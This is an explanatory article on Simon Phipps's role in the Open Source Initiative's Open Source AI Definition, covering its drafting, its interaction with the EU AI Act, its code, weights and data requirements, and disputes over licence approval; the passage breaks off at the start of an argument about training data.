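# Simon Phipps and the Open Source AI Definition

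## Simon Phipps, the OSI and the drafting of the definition

Simon Phipps is a former president of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. He has been its director for standards and European policy since 2020. The OSI released version 1.0 of a separate Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, and Mer Joyce, a professional facilitator, led the drafting. Phipps explained and defended the definition in talks, podcasts and short posts.

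### Open source and the parts of an AI system

Programmers write software as source code, text that a person can read and alter. Most users receive it translated into machine instructions, which are very hard to change. Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share the program without asking permission. These four freedoms come from the free software movement of the 1980s.

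The label "open source" dates from a strategy session in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2023 in review*, and the OSI was founded the same month. One of its first tasks was to write the Open Source Definition, which Maffulli described in the Changelog podcast episode *What exactly is Open Source AI?* as a ten-point checklist for licences.

The OSI's authority over the term "open source" depends on voluntary acceptance. It checks licences against the definition and publishes a list of those that pass, which it calls "a nexus of trust" for developers, companies and governments. In its announcement of the AI text, the Open Source Initiative (2024) presented itself as the globally recognised "authority that defines Open Source". After a quarter of a century, that is a fair description for software licences, but it was much less certain that people would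 show the same deference to a text about AI models.

A machine-learning system has more parts than an ordinary program. Training data is the text, images or other material from which the system learns. Training code runs through this data many times and adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the output comes close to what the developers want. Inference code loads the finished weights and runs the model for a user. Mo Zhou, a developer of Debian, a volunteer-built version of Linux, described these parts in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 5*, a 2022 podcast transcript. Zhou's example was a photo application that can find your pet in a collection of pictures. Zhou argued that Debian would need the data, the training code and the inference code to distribute it as free software, and that the application would be incomplete if any of them were missing.

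The old definition gives no clear answer here. Its second criterion requires the source code, meaning the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. People rarely disagree about what that is for ordinary software, but for a trained model it could be the weights or the training data. A developer can fine-tune the weights, training them a little further on a small new dataset, without ever seeing the original data. But the reliable way to remove a set of documents from everything the model has learned is to go back to the original data and train again. The Open Source Initiative described working out what the second criterion means for AI as the top objective of the whole exercise. Data also raises legal problems that code mostly avoids. The Initiative's *Takeaways from the “Defining Open AI” community workshop* pointed out that many different laws cover data and that they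 often vary from country to country.

### Phipps's career and role at the OSI

Phipps was chief open source officer at Sun Microsystems, a maker of workstations and servers, from 2005 to 2010. He recounts in *About The Author* that he oversaw the conversion of the Java platform, the Solaris operating system and most of Sun's other products to free software. He first joined the OSI's board as an observer in 2008, and later served as director, as secretary and twice as president. He moved to the policy and standards post in early 2020, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Our team* page.

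That role had little to do with AI. The OSI's review of 2023 lists Phipps and Deb Bryant, the US policy director, under "policy and standards", where their main European concern was the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products that contain software. The review puts the AI definition under a separate heading, "advocacy and outreach". The eleven posts Phipps wrote for the OSI's blog between April 2022 and April 2023 fit this division. Most are about European legislation, technical standards and the patents that hinder their implementation, and none is about a definition of open source AI.

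The split was still visible the next winter at FOSDEM, a large annual meeting of open source developers in Brussels. FOSDEM's speaker page *Simon Phipps* (2024) lists him for four sessions that February, on regulation and EU policy. Maffulli presented the AI work at the same meeting.

### How the OSI drafted the text

The OSI began work on the definition in July 2022 with Deep Dive: AI, a series of podcast interviews and four online panels with lawyers, researchers and people from companies and civil society. A report followed in early 2023. Its main finding was that the usual approach to software licensing could not cover an AI system.

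Staff then proposed to partner organisations that they follow the method used to draft version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence. They would work through 2024 towards a result in 2025. The partners unanimously thought this too long, because companies were already using "open source AI" loosely and EU regulators might write their own definition before the community had one. So the board set a deadline of October 2024. It also required that the text have support from developers, deployers and users of AI and from the people whom AI decisions affect, and that it come with real examples of systems that qualify. The Open Source Initiative later conceded that the pace had sometimes got in the way of consensus.

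The first meeting took place on 21 June 2023 at Mozilla's San Francisco headquarters and lasted four hours. People from Mozilla, Creative Commons, the Wikimedia Foundation, the Internet Archive and a few other organisations attended in a personal capacity, together with Maffulli and three OSI board members. The Open Source Initiative's *Towards a definition of “Open Artificial Intelligence”* (2023) reports that participants generally agreed that the existing definition did not cover AI. Most also wanted no limits on what people may use a system for, though several sympathised with the ethical motives for such limits. One participant said that the licence of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, banned medical uses, and that this hindered researchers trying to help people with locked-in syndrome. The group was split on how much of the training data developers should reveal, and that disagreement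 lasted throughout the process.

In the autumn of 2023 the OSI hired Joyce's firm, Do Big Good, to run what it called a co-design process, in which the people who will build, use or live with the result help to write it. The public phase opened in October at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. Workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa reworked the four freedoms for AI. The wording they arrived at lets people:

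- use the system for any purpose without having to ask permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose.

The Open Source Initiative's *Closing the 2023 rounds of Deep Dive AI with first draft piece* (2023) describes the editing of draft 0.0.3 in unusual detail. Maffulli wrote the draft, which deliberately borrowed heavily from the free software definition. He cut the words "without any limitation" from the freedoms to use and share, partly because Pamela Chestek, a lawyer on the OSI's board, had recommended it, and partly because of a question about copyleft at the Monterey workshop. Copyleft licences oblige anyone who passes on a modified version to grant the same freedoms, and a right to share "without any limitation" could seem to forbid that obligation.

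Joyce and Ruth Suehle moderated one more workshop in San Jose, California, in December. Hermoni and Edelsohn, two participants, describe the group as putting together an initial proposal for the definition. By then, people who could not travel had complained that in-person meetings excluded them, and the OSI moved the work online.

The document had a basic structure by the time Maffulli spoke at FOSDEM in February 2024. His slides, *Moving a step closer to defining Open Source AI* (2024), list a definition of an AI system, a preamble, a section on matters out of scope, the four freedoms and a licence checklist. The document did not yet specify which parts of a system a developer must release. Four working groups addressed this question in February and March, each examining one system: Llama 2, Meta's language model; BLOOM and Pythia, two language models from research collaborations; and OpenCV,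 a computer vision library. The OSI lists 32 working group members. Some had answered a public call, and Do Big Good had sought out others from groups that such processes tend to miss. They came from companies such as Meta, Intel and Microsoft, from universities, and from organisations in countries including Ghana, Botswana and Ethiopia. Each group voted on which components people need to exercise the four freedoms, and Maffulli's team put the results into draft 0.0.6 on 10 March.

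From May to July, volunteers tested the drafts on 13 AI systems whose makers called them open. Most reviewers could not finish because they could not find the necessary documentation on the public internet. The OSI took this as a reason to keep certifying licences, as it does for software, and not to certify individual AI systems unless their makers help.

Anyone could comment during the drafting. The Open Source Initiative's *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* invited people to write in the forum, annotate the draft or join an online town hall. The OSI held 21 of these town halls between 12 January and 18 October 2024, roughly every two weeks at first and weekly from September. Maffulli hosted them, with some help from Nick Vidal, the community manager. In September, Maffulli and the board member Justin Colannino presented draft 0.0.9 at the Open Source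 Summit in Vienna, in a session titled "The Open Source AI Definition Is (Almost) Ready".

In the last weeks of drafting, Joyce led a workshop in Paris on 10 and 11 October for 18 experts on training data, the most contentious part of the text. The first release candidate was already out, and Vidal took comments on it at a town hall on 11 October, recorded in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition Town Hall* (2024). A second candidate soon followed. In Debian's mailing-list thread *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), developers were still attacking the text the day after its release.

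The OSI published version 1.0 at All Things Open on 28 October, a year after opening the public phase at the same conference. Carlo Piana, the chair of the board, said the board was confident that the result met the standards of the Open Source Definition. He also said that the staff had followed the board's directives faithfully. Maffulli was more cautious, calling the process "a difficult journey" and the text a starting point. All Things Open's *OSI to host State of the Source Track on Tuesday, October 29* (2024) lists Maffulli and Joyce as joint presenters of the definition the next day.

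Maffulli (2024), in *Members Newsletter*, reports more than 150 participants in the forum and over 50 volunteers in the co-design work, from 29 countries. Google, Amazon and GitHub were among the sponsors in 2023, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a US philanthropy, later paid for outreach abroad. After the release, the board voted to set up a sub-committee on AI to work out how to revise the definition. Maffulli has since left the OSI, which made the next version of the definition part of the job when it sought a successor.

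### What Phipps contributed

Phipps is not known to have contributed to the drafting of the definition. The OSI does not name him among the participants in the San Francisco meeting, the four working groups or the Paris workshop on data, or among the reviewers of the 13 systems. When the OSI credits someone with a particular change of wording, as with the phrase that Chestek wanted removed, it credits people other than Phipps.

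This does not prove that Phipps had no influence. The OSI did not ask participants in the autumn 2023 workshops to make their names public, and any advice he gave colleagues by telephone would not appear in a forum. The deadline was set partly out of fear that a definition would be written in Brussels, where Phipps was the OSI's most experienced person. Someone probably asked for his opinion, but this is a guess, and nothing published shows that he contributed to the text.

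His public part is better documented. On 1 November 2023 he co-hosted an episode of *FLOSS Weekly*, a podcast about free and open source software, and talked about advising the European Commission, which he was due to visit the following week. He thought the officials drafting the EU's new software liability rules knew their subject, but he doubted that anybody yet understood AI well enough to regulate it, and said he had "no clue how to write regulations about AI", according to the machine-made transcript, TWiT's *FLOSS Weekly 756 Transcript* (2023). Nine days later, at SFSCon, a free software conference in Bolzano, Italy, he gave a keynote on regulation, AI and software freedom. He also moderated a roundtable there, SFSCon's *The Future of Software Freedom* (2023), on whether free software advocates should help to shape the coming rules for AI.

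There is little record of Phipps's involvement during the drafting itself. On 18 October 2024 he posted a link to that day's town hall and correctly guessed that it would be the last before version 1.0. The post survives in a mirror of his account. According to the account's profile, old posts are deleted automatically, so he may well have written others like it.

Phipps's two appearances most directly about the definition came after its release. At Open Source Experience, a conference in Paris on 4 and 5 December 2024, he gave a talk called "What is Open Source AI? The Journey to a Definition". It is the only entry under his name in the Open Source Initiative's timeline of the project, which lists dozens of events over two and a half years. In January 2025 he and Maffulli were the guests on Hackaday's *FLOSS Weekly Episode 816* (2025), where the hosts asked why AI needed a new definition,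 whether it had been controversial, and why the OSI had stepped in.

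## Why Phipps said AI needed a definition

Phipps's fullest published account of why AI needed its own definition is *Regulation, AI and the State of Software Freedom in Europe*, his keynote in Bolzano in November 2023. He asked whether software freedom was still a realistic aim. For many years, he wrote, developers had relied on a waiver of liability in the licence and on the recipient's ability to examine and run the code. Cloud services, AI and many new European regulations had since "eroded that dream". AI was only part of the talk. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes fifth in a list of ten European laws and consultations that affected free software that year.

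### Open source as user agency

Phipps described open source by what it lets people do. Users and developers can "decide for themselves how and where to use a technology", and can do so "without the need to engage with another party". His closing slides repeat these two points as "User Retains Agency" and "Optional Intermediation". Neither point mentions source code or licences, so the description can also apply to AI, where people disagree about what the source code is.

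Phipps's slides do not work through any examples, but two common cases show how the description applies. Suppose a hospital uses a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The hospital needs an account and has to accept the company's terms. The company can raise the price, replace the model with a different version or close the service, and the hospital cannot move the model into its own building, where the patient records are. This arrangement fails both halves of the description. It would still fail if the company published all its code under an open source licence but kept the weights private, because the hospital could not run the model without them.

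Suppose the hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. Nobody can switch it off, but the licence still matters. If the licence bans medical use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, the hospital may need the developer's permission. Without such terms, the hospital can use the model as it likes. It can also pay another firm to run the model, which is consistent with Phipps's position because he only asked that intermediaries be optional.

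Changing the model is harder to judge. The hospital's staff can fine-tune it without asking anybody. But if they discover that it learned from faulty medical records and want to retrain it without those records, they need the original data, which perhaps only the developer has. On a strict reading of Phipps's phrase about *using* a technology, the hospital already has everything it needs, but if using includes being able to repair the technology, the hospital still depends on the developer. Phipps's description therefore clearly rules out the hosted model but does not settle how much data must come with a downloaded one.

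### Software, weights and data

Another slide divides a typical machine-learning system into software, model and data. The software covers training, testing, inference and analysis. Any of it that is "written by a human and copyrightable" must be open source. The model consists of the architecture (the layout of the network), the weights and the training parameters. Phipps wanted no restrictions on who can use these components, how they use them, or whether they retrain or redistribute them.

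The wording probably differs because of copyright. An open source licence permits things that copyright would otherwise forbid. On an earlier slide, Phipps asked whether models have copyright at all and answered "Maybe". If they have none, such a licence has nothing to permit, but a developer could still restrict users by contract. A rule against restrictions would work whether or not models have copyright.

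There is no rule for raw data and prepared datasets. Phipps wrote that data is "not the preferred form for making modifications to model/weights", and asked, without answering, whether the definition could therefore ignore the original data. Version 1.0 later required a detailed description of the data instead of the data itself.

The slide gives no reason for the claim about the preferred form. The obvious one is that people can fine-tune a model without its original training data. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't mean a definition can ignore the data. The preferred form matters only for changing a program, but open source also promises the freedom to study it. Someone who wants to know why a model performs worse for one group of patients than another may well need to see its training data.

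OSI board member Justin Colannino had raised a related doubt a month before, in a talk in Halifax, Canada. In his slides, the Open Source Initiative's *Why Open Source AI matters* (2023), he asked whether the preferred form for modification is still the right focus, or whether a definition should start from open source's goals of autonomy, transparency and collaborative improvement.

### Which parts were Phipps's own

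Much of the AI material in the keynote was in common use at the OSI. Colannino's slides divide an AI system into four parts, listing the architecture and the weights separately, and describe the software and the data in almost the same words Phipps used. The slides do not attach any rules to the parts.

The slide on the "building blocks" of AI follows Maffulli's speech to a legal workshop (*The importance of Open Source AI and the challenges of liberating data*, 2023). Maffulli explained that hardware takes money, and knowledge takes money and time. Data also involves copyright, database rights, privacy law and contracts, which Phipps's slide sums up as "Gazillions of laws".

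The same speech contains the "Golden Rule" from the GNU Manifesto, the founding text of the free software movement. In Phipps's version, if I like a machine-learning system, I *must share* it with other people who like it. This makes sharing a duty, whereas open source licences only permit it. In his FOSDEM slides three months after the keynote, Maffulli changed the rule to "must be free to share", which fits open source better. He also repeated Phipps's short history of open source's origins word for word. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for people who manage open source in organisations, was still using both the history and the revised rule in a January 2025 presentation.

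User agency was not a new idea at the OSI either. In the report on its first drafting meeting, the OSI described open source as "self-sovereignty" for users and objected to having to ask a gatekeeper for permission. But the two-part wording about deciding how and where, without another party, and the rules for software and weights are not in that report or in Maffulli and Colannino's slides. These parts are the most likely to be Phipps's own, though he may have taken them from a colleague.

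Maffulli and Phipps shared slides but did not agree on everything. In his speech Maffulli opposed using copyright to stop people collecting training data, arguing that large companies would gather it anyway. Nine days before the keynote, Phipps said on *FLOSS Weekly* that he did not know whether developers should need the authors' permission to train AI on open source code. In TWiT's machine-generated transcript, he goes on to describe AI as "sucking the juices out of open source software" and putting its developers out of work. His guest, the lawyer Luis Villa, replied that Oracle had used similar language about Google's Android.

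### The argument from urgency

Phipps gave three reasons on a slide headed "Why now": the AI Act, confusion on the market together with "the emergence of gatekeepers", and the speed at which new models were appearing. He added that a lack of clarity helps whoever shouts loudest. Maffulli and the OSI made a fuller argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Companies were describing models as open source when they were not.
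2. EU law was about to treat open source AI differently from other AI.
3. If the open source community did not define the term, regulators would do it instead.
4. So the community had to agree on a definition quickly.

There was good evidence for the first premise. Maffulli (2023), in *Now is the time to define Open Source AI*, complained that developers were announcing one "open" model after another, each with "some restriction somewhere" in its terms. Phipps saw this as a problem that software had already faced. His slide on "fauxpen source" lists AI alongside the Server Side Public License, a software licence that places heavy conditions on anyone who offers the program as an online service.

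Phipps also praised CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for avoiding the term "open source AI". At some point before the town hall of 18 October 2024, he quoted a passage in which CISA chose to call models with widely available weights "open foundation models". He commented, "CISA not saying 'open source AI' until it is defined. Bravo." The praise was a little generous, since CISA had used "open source artificial intelligence" in the title of the same article. In the quoted passage, CISA also gives precision as its reason for the choice and does not mention waiting for a definition.

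The keynote quotes the wrong part of the law to support the second premise. The passage on the slide comes from Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. Parliament adopted this draft in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The article set out duties for providers of foundation models, which are large models on which others build applications. These duties applied whether or not the provider used a free and open source licence, so a definition of open source AI would not have helped anybody under that article. The passage does support another claim in the keynote, that open source developers "can't opt out" of regulation.

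The same draft contained better evidence, because Parliament had also added an exemption for AI components under open source licences, and an exemption has to specify what it covers. Maffulli made this point in his newsletter, writing that "nobody knows what that means". *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?*, an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, called the draft ambiguous because one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) seemed to contradict Article 28b.

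The third premise comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which gave it as a reason for the October 2024 deadline. It does not appear on Phipps's slides, and what he said on *FLOSS Weekly* partly counts against it. Although AI regulation worried him, he was "really pleased" that the US and Europe were legislating early. The EU had left the web alone for twenty years before it passed its privacy law, the GDPR, and by then, in his view, too many people's livelihoods depended on the way the web worked. He expected an early law to contain mistakes, but ones that people could point out and have corrected. If he is right, a poor definition from the EU would have been a fixable problem.

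In the month of the keynote, *Open Source AI* (Emanuilov and Suksi, 2023) added to the competition from regulators by offering its own working definition as part of an EU-funded project.

### What the EU did

EU legislators did write their own description in the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, almost three months before the OSI released version 1.0. The third premise was therefore correct, but the OSI's deadline was too late to influence the Act.

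The main exemption is in Article 53(2), which covers general-purpose models, the final Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider qualifies if the licence allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution" and if the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage are public. Qualifying providers do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Qualifying providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

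The EU still requires all providers, whether or not their models are open, to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Recital 104* gives the reason: an open source release does not necessarily reveal much about the data. This is close to the worry behind Phipps's open question.

A separate exemption in Article 2 covers whole AI systems under free and open source licences. The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it "surprisingly limited" because it does not cover prohibited or high-risk systems. Systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must also meet the Act's transparency rules.

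The EU did not adopt the OSI's definition. The rights the EU requires, to access, use, modify and distribute a model, resemble the four freedoms, but it requires far fewer components. A provider can keep its training code and any detailed description of its data private and still qualify for the EU exemption. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, failed the OSI's review because required components were missing. It could probably qualify for the exemption, though, because Mistral had released the weights under the Apache licence, which the OSI approves for software.

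The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) interpret the exemption as excluding licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require further permission above a certain number of users. The OSI would reject all of these too. The exemption also does not cover a provider that offers a model only on its own platform and charges for access, which matches the result for the hospital that relied on a company's servers.

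In other places the guidelines depart from the OSI's position:

- Providers may add proportionate safety terms that restrict use where there is a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The OSI requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.
- Providers may check who users are before giving them access, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly. Such a user has to deal with another party, which Phipps wanted to make unnecessary.
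- Access must be free of charge. Open source licences allow people to sell copies.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. It dates the public consultation on them to April and May 2025. By then the OSI's definition had been out for six months, so the early deadline at least gave the OSI a finished text to cite. But the Commission had little room to adopt it, because the Act lists what a provider must publish and guidelines cannot add training code or data information to that list.

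The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no changes to Article 53, which contains the open source exemption. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that wrongly relies on the exemption, and so fails to produce the required documentation, could now be fined.

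## What the definition requires of code, weights and data

The official text of version 1.0, on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) website, is about two pages long. It consists of a preamble, the four freedoms, a list of what a developer must release and a few definitions. It was still the current version in November 2026, when the OSI reported in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. The OSI has also set up a two-year research post whose work includes looking at possible revisions (*Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*).

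Suppose a university lab trains a model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests diagnoses. The training data consists of medical articles under open licences, a crawl of public health websites, textbooks bought from a publisher, and patient records from the university's own hospital. The lab wants to call the model open source, and a clinic in another country wants to use it.

### The four freedoms in practice

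The freedom to use the system covers any purpose, so the lab cannot limit the model to research or forbid insurers to run it, even for good safety reasons. The clinic would still have to obey its country's medical device laws, because the definition only concerns the terms the developer sets. On its FAQ page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the OSI treats rules on responsible use as a separate discussion.

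The clinic's staff would learn little about the model by reading its weights, so to study it they also need the code and a description of the data.

The freedom to modify allows the clinic to fine-tune the model on its own patients' notes. If the lab had trained the model to refuse questions about drug doses, the clinic could train it to answer them.

The clinic can also share the model, changed or unchanged, and the lab cannot stop it from charging for copies. But version 1.0 lets the lab use copyleft terms.

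These freedoms apply to each part of a system as well as to the whole. Under version 1.0, a developer who calls a release "Open Source weights" must also provide the code and data information behind the weights. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) describes this as a "take it or leave it" approach, with an exception for training data.

The developer must therefore grant all four freedoms in a licence and also supply the preferred form for modification, which consists of code, parameters and data information. These roughly match the software, model and data on Phipps's 2023 slide, except that Phipps had no rule for data.

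### Code

The lab must release the complete source code it used to train and run the system, under OSI-approved licences. This includes the programs that processed and filtered the data, the training code with its settings, the tests, and the inference code. In the example, the clinic would get the script that removes names from patient records and the one that throws out duplicate web pages. It could then see that the lab had discarded every record shorter than fifty words.

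The original Open Source Definition does not require developers to supply a compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions. The OSI explains in its FAQ that the AI definition requires training code because, unlike compilers, it is not standardised, so other people could not build a new version of the system without the developer's own code.

The requirement to release the code that passes data through training may be the hardest for companies to accept. Maffulli told Davies in *What is open source AI?* that companies do not want to release this code, because "that's where the innovation happens".

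### Weights

The lab must publish the parameters under "OSI-approved terms". The OSI chose "terms" instead of "licences" because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights. Michael Dolan, a lawyer at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, told TechTarget for *A legal minefield* that a weights file is basically data and contains nothing copyrightable. If Dolan is right, the weights may be free by their nature, which the definition allows. Even then, the OSI expects developers to state explicitly that the weights are freely available.

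The definition is less clear about whether the lab must also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at earlier stages of training. Version 1.0 mentions them only as something the parameters "might include". Researchers who want to see when a model learned something need these copies, but the clinic can run and fine-tune the model without them.

### Data information and the four kinds of data

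For data, the lab must publish a complete description of everything it trained on. The description must cover the data's source, scope and characteristics, and how it was obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered. The lab must also list all data that is publicly available or that third parties can provide, with directions for getting each. It must release the description and lists under OSI-approved terms too.

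The FAQ sorts training data into four kinds by what the law allows people to do with it. The table applies these kinds to the example. The lab has to describe all four kinds.

| Kind of data | In the example | What the lab supplies | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Openly licensed articles | The articles themselves, according to the FAQ | Train on the same articles |
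| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Web crawl | A list of the pages and where to find them | Collect the pages that still exist |
| Obtainable: a third party provides it, perhaps for a fee | Purchased textbooks | The list of titles and where to buy them | Buy the same collection |
| Unshareable: the developer cannot pass it on | Patient records | A detailed description only | Build a similar dataset from its own records |

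The OSI's FAQ requires developers to share open data, but the official text, version 1.0, only requires them to list it and say where to get it. The lab could meet the literal wording with a page of links. The OSI's checklist for reviewers does not settle the matter, because it includes datasets among the default components but also covers how to judge a system whose datasets are missing. Maffulli's later summary, in the OSI's *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, is stricter than all three: "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)". On that reading, the lab would have to release any web pages it could lawfully republish, as well as the articles. The official text does not support this, and a developer could reasonably rely on the text.

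One reason to accept a list of web pages is legal. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out that EU copyright law lets developers copy many works to train on them, but not put those works back online. If the definition required the lab to publish its crawl, the lab could train its model legally and then break the law by releasing it as open source. But web pages disappear. In three years the clinic might find only half of them, and would have to use the lab's description to replace the rest.

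The OSI compares the textbook case to open hardware, where the plans are free but some parts have to be bought. The definition does not limit the price or cover the case where the publisher sold the collection only to the lab. The clinic could not obtain it, so the lab might want to classify it as unshareable. The FAQ allows this for "explainable reasons" and gives personal information as its example. An exclusive contract is also explainable, but if that is a good enough reason, a company could make its data unshareable by signing one.

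The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had the case of the patient records most in mind. The lab's description must be detailed enough for a hospital to create a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. With federated learning, the lab might not have a dataset to describe, because several hospitals each train on their own records and send only the resulting changes to the model to a central server. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a post on draft 0.0.8, the OSI accepted that such a model could still qualify if the code and instructions allowed someone to train an equivalent one on different data.

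### What "substantially equivalent" means

The data information is sufficient if "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". In the same post, the OSI compared this to cooking, saying that the developer must disclose the ingredients, where they came from and how to prepare the dish.

The clinic would start with the lab's code and the open articles. It would collect the surviving web pages, buy the textbooks and substitute its own patient records, then train a new model. The new weights would not match the lab's. Barker (2024) criticized the definition for this, arguing that a description does not guarantee that anyone can recreate the data exactly, and that even slightly different data will produce different weights.

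Barker is right about the weights, but version 1.0 does not promise identical ones. The OSI argues that even the people who built a model find it hard to repeat its training reliably. It also notes that the definition for software does not require exact reproducibility. Draft 0.0.8 said the skilled person could use "the same or similar data". The OSI removed those words before version 1.0, but similar data must still be acceptable, since nobody outside the lab can train on its patient records. According to Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, a developer can pass the test by releasing the data or documenting it well enough.

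The definition does not specify how closely a rebuilt system must match the original. Suppose the lab's model and the clinic's each get 85% of diagnoses right, but the clinic's misses a rare disease because the clinic has no patients with it. The two are equivalent on average but very different for a patient with that disease. The FAQ defines a "skilled person" as somebody with the knowledge, experience and competence to do the job. It does not require that person to have the money for training, so the lab could meet the definition even if the clinic could never afford to train the model.

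If the lab does everything the definition requires, the clinic can run, fine-tune and resell the model. It can also check how the lab filtered its data and train a new version without the web crawl. But it cannot read the original patient records, check whether the diagnoses were correct, or remove one hospital ward's records and train again on the rest. The main dispute about the definition is whether this leaves the clinic enough freedom to study and modify the model.

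### Which models qualify

Llama fails on all three components. Meta's licence limits commercial use above certain user numbers, prohibits using Llama to train competing models and restricts some uses and locations, according to TechTarget, so users cannot use the weights for whatever purpose they choose. Davies reports that Meta also does not say where it got the training data for Llama 3.1. Changing the licence would therefore not be enough, as the OSI also said about Llama when it was testing draft 0.0.8.

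The two models that the OSI expected to pass at that stage were Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Both had openly published datasets. Pythia's dataset, the Pile, later went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. The OSI used this to argue for requiring data information instead of the dataset itself, because Pythia might otherwise have stopped being open source when the Pile disappeared.

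Both models passed the volunteers' review, as did Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. The FAQ lists BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon as models that would probably pass with different legal terms, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral as failures. These results are not certifications, and they changed during the process. In the post on draft 0.0.8, Falcon failed for lack of data information, regardless of its licence, but in the FAQ its legal terms are the only obstacle. The OSI does not explain the change. Perhaps the reviewers found more documentation or disagreed about how much was enough.

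Models built on other models are another difficult case. A participant in the OSI's forum asked about fine-tuning a Mistral model and publishing only the new data and code, and argued that this should count as open source because people could apply the same fine-tuning to a different base model. Version 1.0 makes no such exception. It requires a description of *all* the training data, which on a plain reading includes the data Mistral used. If the medical lab had started from Mistral's weights, it could not have met the definition without Mistral's help.

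Few recent models meet the definition. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk looked at 68 models in May 2026 and found that 28 were closed and none of the other 40 counted as open source AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek moved from a custom licence with use restrictions to the MIT licence, which the OSI approves, but it would also need to publish its training code and information about its training data.

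The OSI's preferred example is still Ai2's Olmo. Either O'Grady did not include Olmo or he judged it more strictly. In the OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. She writes that this was only possible because Olmo is open source AI. That overstates what the definition guarantees, because the researchers used the full dataset and the checkpoints, and a model can meet version 1.0 without its full dataset and perhaps without any checkpoints.

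### Mitchell's objection to "OSI-approved" terms

The AI definition requires "OSI-approved" terms, so a developer could publish everything, including the data, under a new licence that lets anyone do anything, and the release would not qualify until the OSI approved that licence. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell pointed this out in *Open Source When We Say So*, soon after the definition's release. The older Open Source Definition never mentions the OSI, so a new software licence could meet its criteria before the OSI had looked at it. The OSI has also refused to approve some licences that it considered open but redundant. Mitchell allowed that the drafters might have written the phrase without thinking about it.

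The OSI does not seem to have replied to him directly. It comes closest to an answer in a footnote to its checklist, where it explains that "OSI-approved terms" means it will review the terms for conformity with the Open Source Definition. The footnote identifies the standard the OSI will apply, but it also confirms that developers have to wait for a review.

Nearly two years later, Mitchell's hypothetical licence exists. OpenMDW-1.1 is a short permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that covers a model's weights, code, data and documentation together. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted it to the OSI on 13 August 2026. NVIDIA was already using it for 19 models, including the large language model Nemotron 3 Ultra. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), on the licence's own website, counts 48 groups of models from 12 publishers under this version or the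 previous one. On the day Dolan applied, any component required by version 1.0 of the definition failed it if available only under OpenMDW, whatever else the developer had released. Approval would not make all these models open source AI, because OpenMDW does not oblige anyone to publish training code or data information.

Reviews can also take a long time. Moming Duan (2026) first submitted the ModelGo licences, another set written for AI, in February 2025. In the minutes of its *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025), the Open Source Initiative called them the first "serious" open source AI licence it had received. In July 2026 Duan complained that the review had stalled again, and the licences then went on the board's agenda for September, 19 months after Duan first submitted them.

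OpenMDW ends the rights of anyone who sues over a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless they were sued first. A programmer who found their own code in the training data could lose the right to use the model by going to court. Somebody should review whether that is acceptable in an open source licence. Smith (2026) wrote in *For Approval*, while the OSI was discussing OpenMDW, that the OSI judges AI licences against both of its definitions and holds them to the same standard as other licences. But the OSI could review licences without making its approval part of what "open source AI" means. It could require terms that meet the Open Source Definition and keep its list of approved licences as a convenient guide to which ones do.

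Developers can avoid the wait by using a licence that the OSI has already approved, such as Apache 2.0. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW instead. Dolan responds that the older licences were written mainly for software and may not clearly cover weights and data.

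## Whether open source AI must include its training data

Version 1.0 lets developers describe their training data instead of releasing it. Many open source developers reject this, and their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People need the source of a system to study and modify it.
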